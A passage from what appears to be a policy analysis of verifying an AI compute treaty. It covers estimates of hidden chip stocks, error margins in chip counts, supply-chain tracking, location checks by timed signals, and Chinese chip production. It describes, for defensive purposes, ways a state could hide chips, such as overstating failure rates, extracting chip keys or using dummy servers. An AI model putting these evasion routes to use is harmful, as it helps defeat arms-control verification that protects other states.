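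At a factor of 3 a year, a verifier would have to lower a 16-chip limit to about five chips after one year, and to less than one after three, to keep the protection it gives today. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, which is one reason their treaty restricts research. The restrictions would slow the decline in the limit only if states obeyed them.

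Baker and colleagues, by contrast, think that preventing violations indefinitely at a given level of computation or capability is likely unviable. They would use verification to oversee the most advanced models while governments prepare defenses against the capabilities that will later spread. On that view, verification can succeed even if a hidden stock eventually becomes dangerous, as long as it stays behind the frontier long enough for governments to prepare.

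### A shrinking share, unless growth stops

A hidden stock falls behind while the industry expands. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's total has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022. At that rate, if a state hid 5 percent of the total and added nothing, the hidden share would drop to 1.5 percent after a year and below 0.5 percent after two. Other states would have far more computing power for defense, and the secret project would be less and less likely to gain a lead.

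A treaty that halts growth in the total number of chips removes this effect, because a hidden stock that starts at 5 percent of the total stays at 5 percent. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let its governing council limit yearly chip production to the amount needed to replace old chips and modestly expand the total.

The limit on training changes the comparison even more. A 90-day run on 10,000 hidden H100s would be about a thirtieth the size of GPT-6 Astra's reported training run. Under a treaty that banned training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, the same run would be 30 times the size of the largest new run other states could lawfully do. So the stricter the agreement, the more a state gains by cheating with a given number of chips, and the more confident the other parties will want to be that nobody has kept undeclared chips.

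Aging would make a hidden stock of chips less useful. Scher and colleagues estimate that an AI chip typically has a useful life of a few years. Owners of declared chips could replace them under the production cap, while the owner of a hidden stock would need a secret supply. But aging would reduce the danger slowly, and if the higher estimates of algorithmic progress are right, better algorithms would increase the stock's capabilities faster than aging reduced them.

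### Hidden chips that run a copied model

A state could also copy or steal a finished model and use its hidden chips only to run it, which is called inference. The expensive training has already happened elsewhere, and no threshold for training runs applies. The verifier also loses the months in which it might have discovered a secret training run, because the state can start using the model as soon as the chips are on.

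Some of these models are free to download, and Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using them. Their treaty instead restricts changes to existing models, with a lower limit of 10²³ FLOP for post-training. At 40 percent utilization, 16 H100s would reach that limit in about six months. They concede that if a model dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe already existed, an agreement would also need more invasive measures to control inference.

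For inference, a verifier needs to know how many copies of a model the chips can run and how fast. The chips first need enough memory to hold the model's weights. A model with a trillion one-byte weights takes up 1,000 gigabytes, and 16 H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory. Those 16 chips would need years for a banned training run, but they could hold this model with some room left for its working data. At 16 chips per copy, 10,000 H100s could hold 625 copies. The draft treaty's 16-chip limit covers memory as well as speed, but it would still allow one copy outside monitoring.

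Speed in FLOP/s is a poor guide to how much inference a chip can do. Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when a model works as an agent on long tasks with a lot of stored context. A Russian news report, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), summarizes the results. Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, the inference capacity of all AI chips sold so far grew by a factor of 4.6, while their peak 8-bit speed grew by a factor of only 2.6. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips accounted for about 73 percent of the inference capacity but 50 percent of the peak speed. For the same number of H100-equivalents, a hidden stock of Blackwell chips could thus do about 2.7 times as much of this work as a stock with the average mix of other chips. These capacities are calculated, and in a test with one model the newest Blackwell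 system achieved about half its predicted output.

Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an upper estimate that nearly 2 billion AI agents could soon exist worldwide if they run on cheap models. A hidden stock with one percent of that computing capacity would support almost 20 million. A state might use them for cyberattacks, or for AI research that makes its remaining chips more useful for training.

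Baker and colleagues mostly set this problem aside, though they note that a frontier model might be dangerous even in small-scale use. Only two of their six layers might verify rules on such use: security features in the chips, and devices that intercept the data passing between chips. Both require access to the chips. They doubt that whistleblowers or interviews would be reliable here, because running a model on a small scale takes so few people.

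## Estimates of the world's AI chips and their margin of error

A verifier needs to know how many chips a state should have before it can say how many the state might be hiding. Companies seldom reveal how many AI chips they buy, so outsiders estimate this from financial reports, factory capacity, trade records and electricity use. These estimates show fairly well which companies own most of the world's computing power, but they are far too rough to reveal 10,000 missing chips.

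### How outsiders count chips

The most common method divides a company's revenue from a chip by the chip's average price. If the company earned $30 billion and the average price was $30,000, it sold about a million chips. If the average price was really $25,000, it sold 1.2 million. Large customers negotiate discounts, so analysts must estimate the average price, and any error in that estimate carries over into the count.

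Epoch AI builds its sales database mainly from figures on revenue, prices and chip volumes from company earnings reports, analysts and the press. The database covers chips from NVIDIA, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. It therefore omits other designs, such as Meta's custom AI chips. Meta has deployed hundreds of thousands of these, according to *Methodology*, Epoch AI's description of how it assigns chips to owners.

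Analysts can also estimate chip production from the supply of parts. A leading AI chip needs a fixed number of high-bandwidth memory stacks, which a factory joins to the processor on an advanced packaging line. If memory makers deliver 8 million stacks in a year and every chip takes eight, the industry can make at most a million chips that year, unless it draws on older stock. The number of wafers that the packaging plants process gives a similar upper limit. Few companies would have to supply the data, since Koopmanschap and Barten note that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC dominates this type of packaging. The actual number of chips will be lower than the limit because some parts fail testing or sit in storage.

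Shipment reports can show where the chips went. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* lists a database of chip imports by country that draws on customs and production data. But customs records can conflict. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports, a gap that Epoch AI considers consistent with smuggling.

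When a company publishes its power capacity, that figure can help estimate how many chips it has. The American cloud company CoreWeave reported that it had 250,000 GPUs and 360 megawatts of capacity at the end of 2024. From CoreWeave's growth that year, Epoch AI calculated that each new GPU needed 1,472 watts, including the equipment around it. For 2025 CoreWeave published only its power capacity, so Epoch AI divided the added megawatts by the power each type of GPU needs. It estimated that CoreWeave had about 497,000 working GPUs by the end of the year. Renting them out at typical prices would have brought in $4.93 billion in 2025, close to the $5.1 billion that CoreWeave reported.

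### From sales to owners

Epoch AI divides NVIDIA's sales among its customers by estimating each customer's share of revenue. Bloomberg's analysts, for example, attributed about 19 percent of NVIDIA's total revenue to Microsoft. Data center products brought in about 88 percent of total revenue, and Epoch AI assumes that Microsoft bought only those products, so it puts Microsoft's share of data center sales at about 21 percent. It then checks this share against Microsoft's capital spending. Epoch AI also raises its chip counts for the largest buyers by 3 to 6 percent, because they probably pay less per chip.

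Most of these inputs are uncertain, so Epoch AI repeats the calculation many times with values drawn from plausible ranges. It reports the median result and a 90 percent interval, which leaves out the lowest and highest 5 percent of results. The table shows its estimates for the end of 2025.

| Owner | H100-equivalents | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Google, all chips | about 5 million | not given |
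| Google, TPUs only | almost 4 million | 3.1 to 4.5 million |
| CoreWeave, including chips awaiting installation | 852,000 | 811,000 to 866,000 |
| xAI | about 550,000 | not given |

The Google figures come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that some figures have no interval because the institute has no probability model for them, so a missing interval doesn't mean that a figure is exact.

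The intervals also do not account for counting errors. Nine days after announcing the ownership data, Epoch AI found that it had counted Oracle's NVIDIA chips twice, once under Oracle and once under "Other". According to Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026), the error had inflated the world total by around a million H100-equivalents, or about 5 percent.

Estimates for countries vary even more, partly because analysts measure different things. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies own just over 5 percent of the world's AI computing power, excluding smuggled chips and computing power rented abroad. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* gets a share of about 11 percent from the same database because it measures the chips' electrical power in gigawatts instead of their speed. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has access to about an eighth of the world's total. The Institute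 for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates China's total for 2026 at 4.6 million H100-equivalents, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. This figure includes smuggled chips and about a million H100-equivalents that Chinese users rent from foreign clouds.

*19 charts that explain the state of AI* (Understanding AI, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that more than 70 percent of the world's AI computing power is in the United States. This is close to the share that the five American companies own, but some of the computing power they own is in data centers abroad. Sales records mostly show which company paid for the chips, so inspectors would need other evidence of which country the chips are in.

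### What the 20.2 million counts

Koopmanschap and Barten take their world total of 20.2 million AI chips from Epoch AI's ownership data. They write that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of these to the companies that own them. Of the rest, they attribute 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to other owners, some of them unknown.

These are almost certainly H100-equivalents and not individual chips, because Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* compares 5.2 million working H100-equivalents with the same world total of 20.2 million. The ownership shares also fit. Seventy-one percent of 20.2 million is 14.3 million, and adding the H100-equivalents of CoreWeave and xAI gives 15.7 million. This suggests that the "traced" chips are the holdings of seven American companies at the end of 2025.

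The number of H100-equivalents differs from the number of physical chips, and the ratio depends on the chip model. CoreWeave's 852,000 H100-equivalents are about 520,000 GPUs, because many of them are faster than an H100. ChinaTalk estimates that China bought about 198,000 of NVIDIA's older, slower A100 chips before American export controls began in 2022, and counts them as 62,000 H100-equivalents. A verifier that compares declarations with sales should therefore count each model separately, or a state could hide an H100 by declaring three A100s in its place.

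The 20.2 million figure is also out of date. The world had about 33 million H100-equivalents by mid-2026 if the 2.6-fold growth in peak speed that *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* reports for the preceding year was steady. Sales have continued to rise since. Juniewicz and You (2026) report in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Broadcom shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s.

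### The balance and its errors

To estimate how many chips a particular state is hiding, a verifier could draw up a balance:

hidden chips = (made + imported) − (scrapped + exported) − declared

Each term in the estimate covers the whole period since the state acquired its first AI chips. If a verifier estimates a national stock at 2 million chips with a 25 percent margin of error, the estimate could be off by 500,000 chips, enough for five clusters of 100,000.

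The next table shows how errors in the separate terms add up. All the numbers are invented.

| Term | Chips | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Made in the country | 500,000 | ± 100,000 |
| Imported | 2,000,000 | ± 300,000 |
| Scrapped | 200,000 | ± 100,000 |
| Exported | 300,000 | ± 90,000 |
| Declared and counted by inspectors | 1,900,000 | none |
| **Hidden** | **100,000** | **± 344,000** |

The balance suggests that 100,000 chips are missing, but the true number could be zero or more than 400,000. The combined error of 344,000 is the square root of the sum of the squared errors. This formula assumes that the errors are independent and so partly cancel out. If all four errors were in the same direction, they would add up to 590,000.

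The combined error depends mostly on the largest individual error. Halving the error for scrapped chips would reduce the combined error only to 333,000, while cutting the import error to 50,000 would reduce it to 175,000. More data of the same kind may not help, because some errors repeat. For example, if an analyst assumes too high an average chip price, the count will be too low in every year that uses that price.

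The accuracy the verifier needs depends on the agreement's compute limit. Under the previous section's assumptions, a secret 90-day run needs 325,000 H100s to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, the highest limit in the published proposals. That is 16 percent of a national stock of 2 million, a gap that good estimates might reveal. Reaching the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in the same time takes only 325 H100s, and to detect that gap the verifier would have to know the stock to within 0.016 percent. Even for CoreWeave, a listed company that publishes unusually detailed data, Epoch AI's interval extends up to 5 percent from the median.

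The same percentage error leaves the most chips in doubt in the country that has the most. If the United States has 70 percent of 20.2 million H100-equivalents, a 5 percent error is about 700,000 H100-equivalents. For the 1.12 million that Epoch AI attributes to China, it would be 56,000. As stocks grow, the number of chips in doubt will grow too unless the estimates improve.

Some of the missing chips may be on their way to a data center. NVIDIA records a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, often a company that assembles servers. Epoch AI estimates that CoreWeave alone had 79,000 GPUs waiting for power at the end of 2025. A verifier would have to set a date for the balance and ask every owner and shipper what it held on that day.

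### Failed and scrapped chips

Epoch AI's world total adds up sales, so it includes chips that have since failed or been scrapped. For CoreWeave, Epoch AI assumed that the company retired about half of its 17,000 oldest GPUs during 2023 and none of its 2023 purchases during 2024. It expects no retirements in 2026 because demand for older models remains strong. The assumed yearly retirement rate therefore ranges from zero to about half, depending on the age of the chips and the state of the market.

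Failure and retirement also affect a balance differently. A failed chip no longer works, but an owner may retire a working chip because a newer one does more with the same electricity. Someone else can buy the old chip and run it for years. If the first owner reports it as scrapped, the balance omits a chip that still exists.

A state could exploit uncertainty about how often chips fail. Suppose that 4 percent of its 2 million chips fail each year, but the verifier knows only that the rate is between 2 and 8 percent. The state could report 160,000 failures instead of 80,000 without looking suspicious. That would leave it with 80,000 undeclared working chips, and it could do the same the next year. Attestation would not expose the lie, since neither a broken chip nor a disconnected one responds.

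The verifier can demand the remains of chips reported as failed, as the draft treaty does by requiring certified destruction. Inspectors could also check serial numbers before the chips are shredded, so that a state could not hand over old models in place of new ones. Comparing failure rates for the same model in different countries might also expose exaggerated reports.

None of this would help with chips that a state says it scrapped before the agreement began. Owners had no reason to keep the remains, and some may have kept poor records. China's early A100 purchases show how much computing power could be hidden this way. ChinaTalk's estimate of these purchases is among its least certain, and the chips are now at least four years old, so China could believably claim that most of them had been scrapped. If all of them were still running in secret, they would provide about 62,000 H100-equivalents.

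### The million-chip bound

Koopmanschap and Barten use the ownership data to estimate that the largest hidden cluster could have no more than about a million chips. They reason that many of the 4.5 million chips that Epoch AI did not trace to a company can probably be traced, which would leave "on the order of a million" unaccounted for.

They give no calculation for the step from 4.5 million to one million, but it is plausible. Most of the remaining NVIDIA chips probably belong to dozens of smaller cloud companies, and NVIDIA knows many of the buyers even if the public does not. About 15 percent of its data center revenue in 2025 came from projects it calls "sovereign AI", in which governments promote computing capacity in their own countries. Since the unknown chips are probably scattered among many owners, a single state is also unlikely to have collected all of them, and in that respect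 a million may be far too high.

The bound may be too low in other ways. Epoch AI estimates that 300,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025, and the upper end of that range exceeds the bound. The double counting of Oracle's chips was as large as the whole bound and went unnoticed until after publication. The bound is also based on the total for the end of 2025. If the unaccounted share stayed at about 5 percent, the bound would have grown to 1.6 million by mid-2026.

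A more serious problem is that tracing chips to a company does not show where they are or what they do. Epoch AI linked 15.7 million H100-equivalents to companies. *AI data centers* estimates that Epoch AI's separate survey of buildings covered 44 percent of the world's AI computing power by September 2026. Purchase records also do not show whether the owner is honest. Epoch AI assumes that NVIDIA's largest customers did not divert or resell their chips to China, which seems reasonable for companies with a lot to lose. The assumption is weaker under a treaty, because a government might order a company to help it cheat. One percent of Google's holdings would be 50,000 H100-equivalents, and these would still count as traced if they were diverted.

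The 1.12 million attributed to China raise a similar difficulty, because Epoch AI assigns them to Chinese companies as a group and does not say how many each company has. That is enough to compare national totals, but if the Chinese government were hiding chips, inspectors would not know which companies to check first.

A state could therefore hide chips from either group, so the bound does not limit the total it could hide. The bound is best read as an estimate of how many chips had no publicly known owner at the end of 2025. Even if it were a limit, it would be a loose one, because a million H100s could perform 10²⁷ FLOP in 29 days.

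### Records that a treaty could open

Much of the error in today's estimates exists only because outsiders cannot see the companies' records. Google presumably knows how many TPUs it has, so an inspector with access to its books could replace the range of 3.1 to 4.5 million with a single figure. The table shows what the main records could add to the balance.

| Records | What they would establish | What would remain uncertain |
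|---|---|---|
| Sales ledgers | How many chips of each model a company sold, and to whom | Who received the chips after a resale |
| Serial numbers and device keys | Which chips are missing from the declarations | Where the missing chips are and whether they work |
| Foundry, packaging and memory records | Whether a company made more chips than it sold | How many chips really failed testing |

Sales ledgers would improve these estimates most, because they remove the guesswork about prices and market shares. But they identify the first buyer more reliably than later ones. About 20 percent of NVIDIA's revenue in its latest financial year came from customers based in Taiwan, many of which probably build servers for others. NVIDIA estimates that 76 percent of its data center revenue from these customers was for end users in the United States and Europe. Since even the manufacturer has to estimate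 where some of its chips end up, a verifier would also need the ledgers of server makers and distributors.

With serial numbers, the verifier would know which chips were missing as well as how many, and could ask the last known owner of each one what happened to it. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, expects a similar benefit from chips that report their location, since the reports would show which chips had been smuggled and which exporters had sold them. For chips without this feature, the verifier would depend on every buyer and reseller to record the serial numbers.

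Foundry data would provide a check on the ledgers. A foundry makes chips for other companies, and it knows how many wafers it processed and roughly how many chips each wafer should yield. But it could overstate the share that fails testing. If it makes a million chips and 85 percent work, but it reports 80 percent, it can divert 50,000 working chips by recording them as waste. Memory deliveries might expose this, because each diverted chip would still need its memory stacks.

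These records are more convincing when they come from companies outside the suspected state's control. A state that imports its chips cannot easily alter the books of NVIDIA, TSMC and the memory makers at once, but a state that makes its own could order its manufacturers to change their ledgers, serial numbers and test results to match. Outsiders already have this difficulty with Huawei, whose shipments Epoch AI estimates from analysts' figures and press reports, assuming that the company sold everything it made.

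## Tracking chips from the factory to the data center

Inspectors could count future chips as they leave the factory, register each one, and follow it to the data center where it will run. A verifier would then not have to rely on anyone else's records of those chips.

### From wafer to server

An AI chip begins as part of a wafer, a disc of silicon 300 millimeters across. A chip factory, or fab, spends months building circuits on the wafer in hundreds of steps, including lithography, in which a machine prints fine patterns with light. A finished wafer has room for about 60 dies (bare processors) the size of the one in an H100.

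Inspectors could count the wafers entering and leaving a fab and use cameras to monitor the exits between visits. They would also need to know which wafers carry AI processors, because the same fab may make phone chips. A state could mislabel a batch, report good wafers as ruined, or order through a front company, as Huawei allegedly did to obtain more than 2 million chips from TSMC, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*.

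Even a small loss at this stage would matter. If 80 percent of the dies work, about 210 wafers are enough for 10,000 H100s, roughly 1 percent of a month's output at a fab that processes 20,000 wafers a month. Seven wafers would supply the 325 H100s that could reach the draft treaty's training limit in 90 days.

The wafers then go to a packaging plant, which cuts them up and mounts each working die beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory. An H100 uses five working stacks, so 10,000 stolen dies would need 50,000 stacks. Inspectors could compare the dies and stacks that arrive with the packages that leave. A state hiding a theft at the plant would have to explain missing memory as well as missing processors, perhaps by claiming that many packages broke during assembly.

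Testing, the next step, gives the manufacturer another chance to record working chips as failures. Inspectors could retest a sample of the rejects and watch the plant destroy them. For each chip that passes, they could record the serial number and the public key that matches the private key inside. The verifier could then recognize individual chips instead of only comparing totals.

Server makers typically mount eight H100s in one machine. An inspector could check the serial numbers against the list from the testing plant and ask about any chips set aside as spares. Shipping is harder to watch because the servers may pass through warehouses and resellers in several countries. Seals on the crates would help, as would a rule that sender and recipient both confirm each handover.

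US export rules require H200 chips bound for China to go from Taiwan to an American testing laboratory first, which allows the government to collect a 25 percent tariff. A verifier could use a similar stop to register chips. But the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) warns that buyers can redirect chips after import.

When the servers reach the data center, inspectors could match the serial numbers again and have each chip sign a message to prove its identity. Cameras and perimeter controls would then have to cover repairs, because a technician could remove a board with eight working chips by claiming it was broken.

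### The register and spot checks

The register links these steps into a chain of custody. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a version in which data center operators tell a central regulator which chips they own and where those chips are, and update the entry when a chip changes owner. Scher and Thiergart rate this as highly feasible within a year.

Inspectors can check a random sample of entries instead of every one. If a fraction *m* of the registered chips is missing, a random sample of *n* chips has a 1 − (1 − *m*)ⁿ chance of including at least one missing chip. The table applies this formula to a state with 2 million registered chips.

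| Missing chips | Share of the register | Checks needed for a 95 percent chance of finding a loss |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 5% | about 60 |
| 10,000 | 0.5% | about 600 |
| 325 | 0.016% | about 18,400 |

A few hundred checks could expose a diversion of 10,000 chips that estimates from sales records would miss. This works only if the owner can neither predict which chips inspectors will choose nor substitute others in time. Inspectors would also have to identify the chips, not just the servers that hold them. In one American case, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, prosecutors allege that smugglers used empty server shells as dummies and shipped the real hardware onward after inspections.

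### Locating a chip with timed signals

Remote checks could cover far more chips than visits could. Satellite positioning is one of the options listed in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, but the signals are weak indoors and an owner can fake them. In *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Brass and Aarne judge timed signals the most promising approach.

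A "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends it back, and the server measures how long the exchange took. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

If an owner says a chip is in Kuala Lumpur and the chip answers a server there within 2 milliseconds, it must be within 300 kilometers of that server. A chip in Beijing, about 4,350 kilometers away, would need at least 29 milliseconds. The owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but cannot make it seem nearer, which is why Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the test as a way to rule out greater distances.

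This check depends on the private key staying inside the chip. An owner could leave a small computer in Kuala Lumpur to receive the signals, but without the key it would have to forward each request to the chip in Beijing, which would delay the reply. If the owner extracted the key, the small computer could sign the replies itself while the chip worked anywhere in the world. Scher and Thiergart consider key extraction the main security problem. In 2024 they expected chips secure enough to withstand attacks by a state to be at least two years away.

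Real networks also make the distance estimates less precise. Data rarely takes a straight path and may wait in equipment along the way, so the true distance is usually well below the maximum. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) therefore proposes combining the results from several landmarks, with information about the network as a supplementary check. Fewer than 500 landmarks could give good accuracy worldwide, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*

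*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) reports a small test that compared the signal times for a cloud machine with its true location and 11 false ones around the world. The times were consistent with the true location and ruled out nine of the false ones. One of the 169 measurement points that responded gave a physically impossible result because its registered location was wrong, so a verifier would have to confirm where its measurement points are. The test shows that signal times can check a machine's location fairly well, but it provides little evidence about whether the method would work against an owner who has stolen a key.

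Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, that the method can locate a chip to within about 20 miles at best. That is often enough for export controls, which mainly depend on whether a chip has left the permitted country. A treaty verifier would still need inspectors or cameras to detect a state moving chips from a declared data center to a secret one across town.

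### Location tracking in late 2026

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) reports that a basic version of the technology has worked on H100s and that a firmware update could add it to chips automatically. NVIDIA has built location estimates into Fleet Intelligence, monitoring software that it plans to require neoclouds outside the United States to use. NVIDIA gave no start date for this requirement and, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, has not disclosed any penalties.

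Fleet Intelligence can check a chip's integrity daily or on demand, but NVIDIA supports this check, called attestation, only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. The service can collect monitoring data from the older H100s but cannot attest their integrity. Tom's Hardware reports that NVIDIA does not automatically receive location data from every customer who uses the software. Physical checks therefore still matter, and NVIDIA says it will continue to visit customers' sites after delivery.

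The US Chip Security Act would require some form of tracking for exported AI chips, but it was not yet law in early December 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved it 42 to 0 in March. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century.

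Even if the act passes, it may not require timed signals. The committee's version, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" and counts periodic on-site audits as one. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that periodic visits need not be random, so an owner could prepare for them. The department could also waive some of the rules if they threatened American competitiveness, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화*.

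The audit option is useful because some data centers have no outside network connection, so their chips cannot answer a landmark. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which argues for the bill, says the bill does not require a kill switch or a mechanism that disables a chip outside a permitted area. A diverted chip could therefore keep working after the government learned it was missing.

Industry has given conflicting signals about whether tracking is feasible. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster, who supports the bill, says NVIDIA's staff privately told him they could track the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). NVIDIA did not confirm his account,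 but its decision to require neoclouds to use the software makes it harder to argue that tracking is infeasible.

An AI treaty would need broader coverage than the act, which deals with chips sent abroad, because most of the world's AI computing power is in the United States. China may also refuse to rely on an American company's software and servers. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reports that China's cybersecurity regulator has already questioned NVIDIA about possible backdoors. Landmarks under joint control might reduce that concern, though each side would also want to test the chips for hidden flaws.

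### Few suppliers and the problem of a secret fab

To track most new AI chips, an inspection agency would need access to only a handful of companies.

| Step or input | Main suppliers | Concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines | ASML | The only maker |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Three firms |
| Production of advanced chips | TSMC | Over 90 percent in 2023, according to CSIS |
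| Advanced packaging | TSMC | Dominant supplier |

The 90 percent figure covers all advanced chips, so TSMC's share of AI processors may differ. Fabs outside this supply chain, especially in China, are the main exception.

The same concentration makes a secret fab for frontier chips implausible today. A state would need EUV machines, each about the size of a bus, along with specialized materials, spare parts and experienced engineers. ASML has delivered only a few hundred of these machines, so a verifier could keep a register of them too. Scher and Thiergart think tracking such equipment would probably make it feasible to prevent covert chip production for years.

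High cost would be a weaker barrier to a secret fab than the shortage of machines. A commercial fab fails if most of its chips are defective, but Scher and Thiergart warn against assuming that a state must follow the methods companies choose to save money. If only 10 percent of the dies worked, a secret fab would need about 1,700 wafers to make 10,000 H100-sized processors. A government might accept that waste, but it would still need 50,000 memory stacks and a packaging line.

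A secret fab would become more realistic if a second company learned to make EUV machines, or if a state could mass-produce good AI chips without them. Scher and Thiergart are particularly concerned that highly capable AI systems could help a state find another way to make chips. Scher and colleagues warn that supply-chain bottlenecks are more likely to loosen the longer an agreement is delayed. A lower compute threshold would also make a secret fab more realistic, since simpler chips would then matter.

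For now, secret output from a known fab is a more serious possibility than a secret fab. The state already has the machines and staff, and it needs to hide only a few hundred wafers. Inspectors with continuous access would make this difficult, but if the state controls the fab, they would have to prevent managers, engineers and security guards from cheating together.

### Chips that are not on the register

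Inspectors need to find and register the chips that companies have already sold, and can then track them like new ones. They could also attach a secure processor and a tamper-proof enclosure to chips that lack good security, which requires physical access to every such chip. Scher and Thiergart estimate that this equipment would take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and install.

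If the owner of a registered chip disconnects it or destroys its key, the verifier doesn't receive the expected reply and can send an inspector. This check can't detect unregistered chips, because the verifier doesn't expect replies from them.

Even when a registered chip goes silent, it may have failed rather than been diverted. At the 4 percent yearly failure rate used in the earlier example, a state with 2 million chips would have about 220 real failures a day. It could hide a few working chips among these failures each day. At ten a day, it would have hidden more than 325 chips in five weeks.

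## Chip production in China by Huawei and SMIC

A verifier can compare China's chip imports with the records of foreign companies, but those records cover little of what China makes for itself. Huawei designs AI chips, and SMIC, China's leading foundry, can manufacture them. Under an agreement, the Chinese government could give orders to Huawei, SMIC and many of the buyers. It already supports the industry through state funds that invest in chipmakers and a national network to pool computing power from public and private data centers, according to RAND's *Full Stack* (2025). The Institute for Progress expects Beijing to keep up demand for Chinese chips through purchasing mandates. Without foreign records of these chips, outsiders have to estimate Huawei's output, and for 2025 the highest estimate was four times the lowest.

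### The Ascend chips and their factories

Huawei calls its AI chips Ascend. The table combines figures from Epoch AI's study of Huawei's production with ChinaTalk's rating for the 910B.

| Chip | Processor dies | Memory | H100-equivalents per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910B | One | 64 GB, high-bandwidth | 0.34 |
| Ascend 910C | Two of about 665 mm² | 128 GB, high-bandwidth | 0.8 |
| Ascend 950PR | Two of about 400 mm² | 128 GB, slower type | 0.5 |
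| Ascend 950DT | Two of about 400 mm² | 96 or 144 GB, high-bandwidth | 0.5 |

The newer 950 scores lower than the 910C partly because Huawei made the dies smaller, so that more of them would work. The scores also differ because Epoch AI rates the 950 by its 8-bit speed but has to use 16-bit speed for the 910C, which has no native support for the H100's 8-bit format.

These ratings probably overstate what a hidden stock of Ascends could do in training. Huawei's software is much less mature than NVIDIA's. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascends but could not complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers on site.

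Export controls keep SMIC from buying extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, so it prints its chips with deep ultraviolet light, which has a longer wavelength. To draw finer lines than a single exposure allows, SMIC exposes the same layer several times with shifted patterns. Each extra exposure takes time and may be slightly misaligned. TrendForce (2025), relaying a report in Taiwan's *Commercial Times*, expected this to reduce the yield, or share of working dies, of SMIC's N+3 process. Epoch AI estimates that N+3 fits half as many transistors per square millimeter as the TSMC process that NVIDIA uses for its Rubin chips.

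SMIC's method also weakens one barrier to secret production, because a register of EUV machines would not cover its AI chips. The older machines it uses are far more common and make ordinary chips too.

SMIC may not remain the main producer. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a study from the research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) describe a network of new factories that they believe Huawei owns and operates, partly through shell companies. Huawei became the world's fourth-largest buyer of chipmaking equipment in 2024, spending $7.3 billion, up from almost nothing in 2022. Some reports suggest these factories could produce more than SMIC. Under an agreement that gave them access only to SMIC, inspectors might therefore miss half of China's advanced production.

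### From wafers to chips

Anyone who knows what happens inside a fab can calculate its output:

chips per month = wafers per month × dies per wafer × yield ÷ dies per chip

Patel and colleagues conservatively estimate that SMIC will have capacity for 60,000 wafers a month on its most advanced processes in 2026. If 10 percent of these wafers were used for the Ascend 950, at about 143 dies per wafer, they would hold about 860,000 dies a month.

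The yield is harder to estimate. In an example from Epoch AI, 70 percent of SMIC's 137 mm² phone chips work. Larger dies are more likely to contain a defect, so at the same defect density only 12 percent of 800 mm² dies would work. The same calculation gives about 35 percent for a 400 mm² die. The fab would then make 6,000 × 143 × 0.35 ÷ 2, or about 150,000 chips a month (1.8 million a year). The next table varies the two least certain inputs.

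| Share of SMIC's advanced wafers | 20% yield | 35% yield | 50% yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 million | 0.9 million | 1.3 million |
| 10% | 1.0 million | 1.8 million | 2.6 million |
| 20% | 2.1 million | 3.6 million | 5.1 million |

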